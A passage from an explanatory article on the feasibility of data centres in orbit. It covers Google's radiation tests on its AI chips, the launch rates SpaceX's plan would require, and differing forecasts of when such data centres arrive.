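Google's radiation tests were encouraging. Its researchers exposed one of the company's AI chips and its host computer to a proton beam. The memory, which was the most sensitive part, first showed irregularities at nearly three times the dose expected over five years in orbit, and no chip failed permanently from the accumulated dose. The researchers estimated that radiation would corrupt about one in three million of a model's answers, which they considered acceptable for running models but possibly not for training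 them. The tests did not measure how often chips would fail from other causes over several years without repair.

SpaceX's longer-term plan goes far beyond any of these requirements. It would add 100 gigawatts of computing in orbit each year, which would require launching about a million tonnes annually. At 100 tonnes per flight, Starship would have to launch 10,000 times a year, or 27 times a day. If the satellites weighed 40 kg per kilowatt, as in Turyshev's example, the plan would require four times as many flights.

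SpaceX's prospectus lists Morgan Stanley and Deutsche Bank Securities, like Citigroup, as managers of its share offering, so their forecasts for Starship deserve the same caution as Citi's forecast for 2040.

Forecasts of when data centres in orbit will arrive differ less than forecasts of their cost. Musk said in early 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. In its prospectus, SpaceX promises only to begin deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028". If deployment slips by two to five years, as most of SpaceX's earlier projects did, it would begin between 2030 and 2033. Forethought's researchers thought orbital data centres were unlikely to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030, but expected them to become competitive within three to five years if Starship stayed on schedule.
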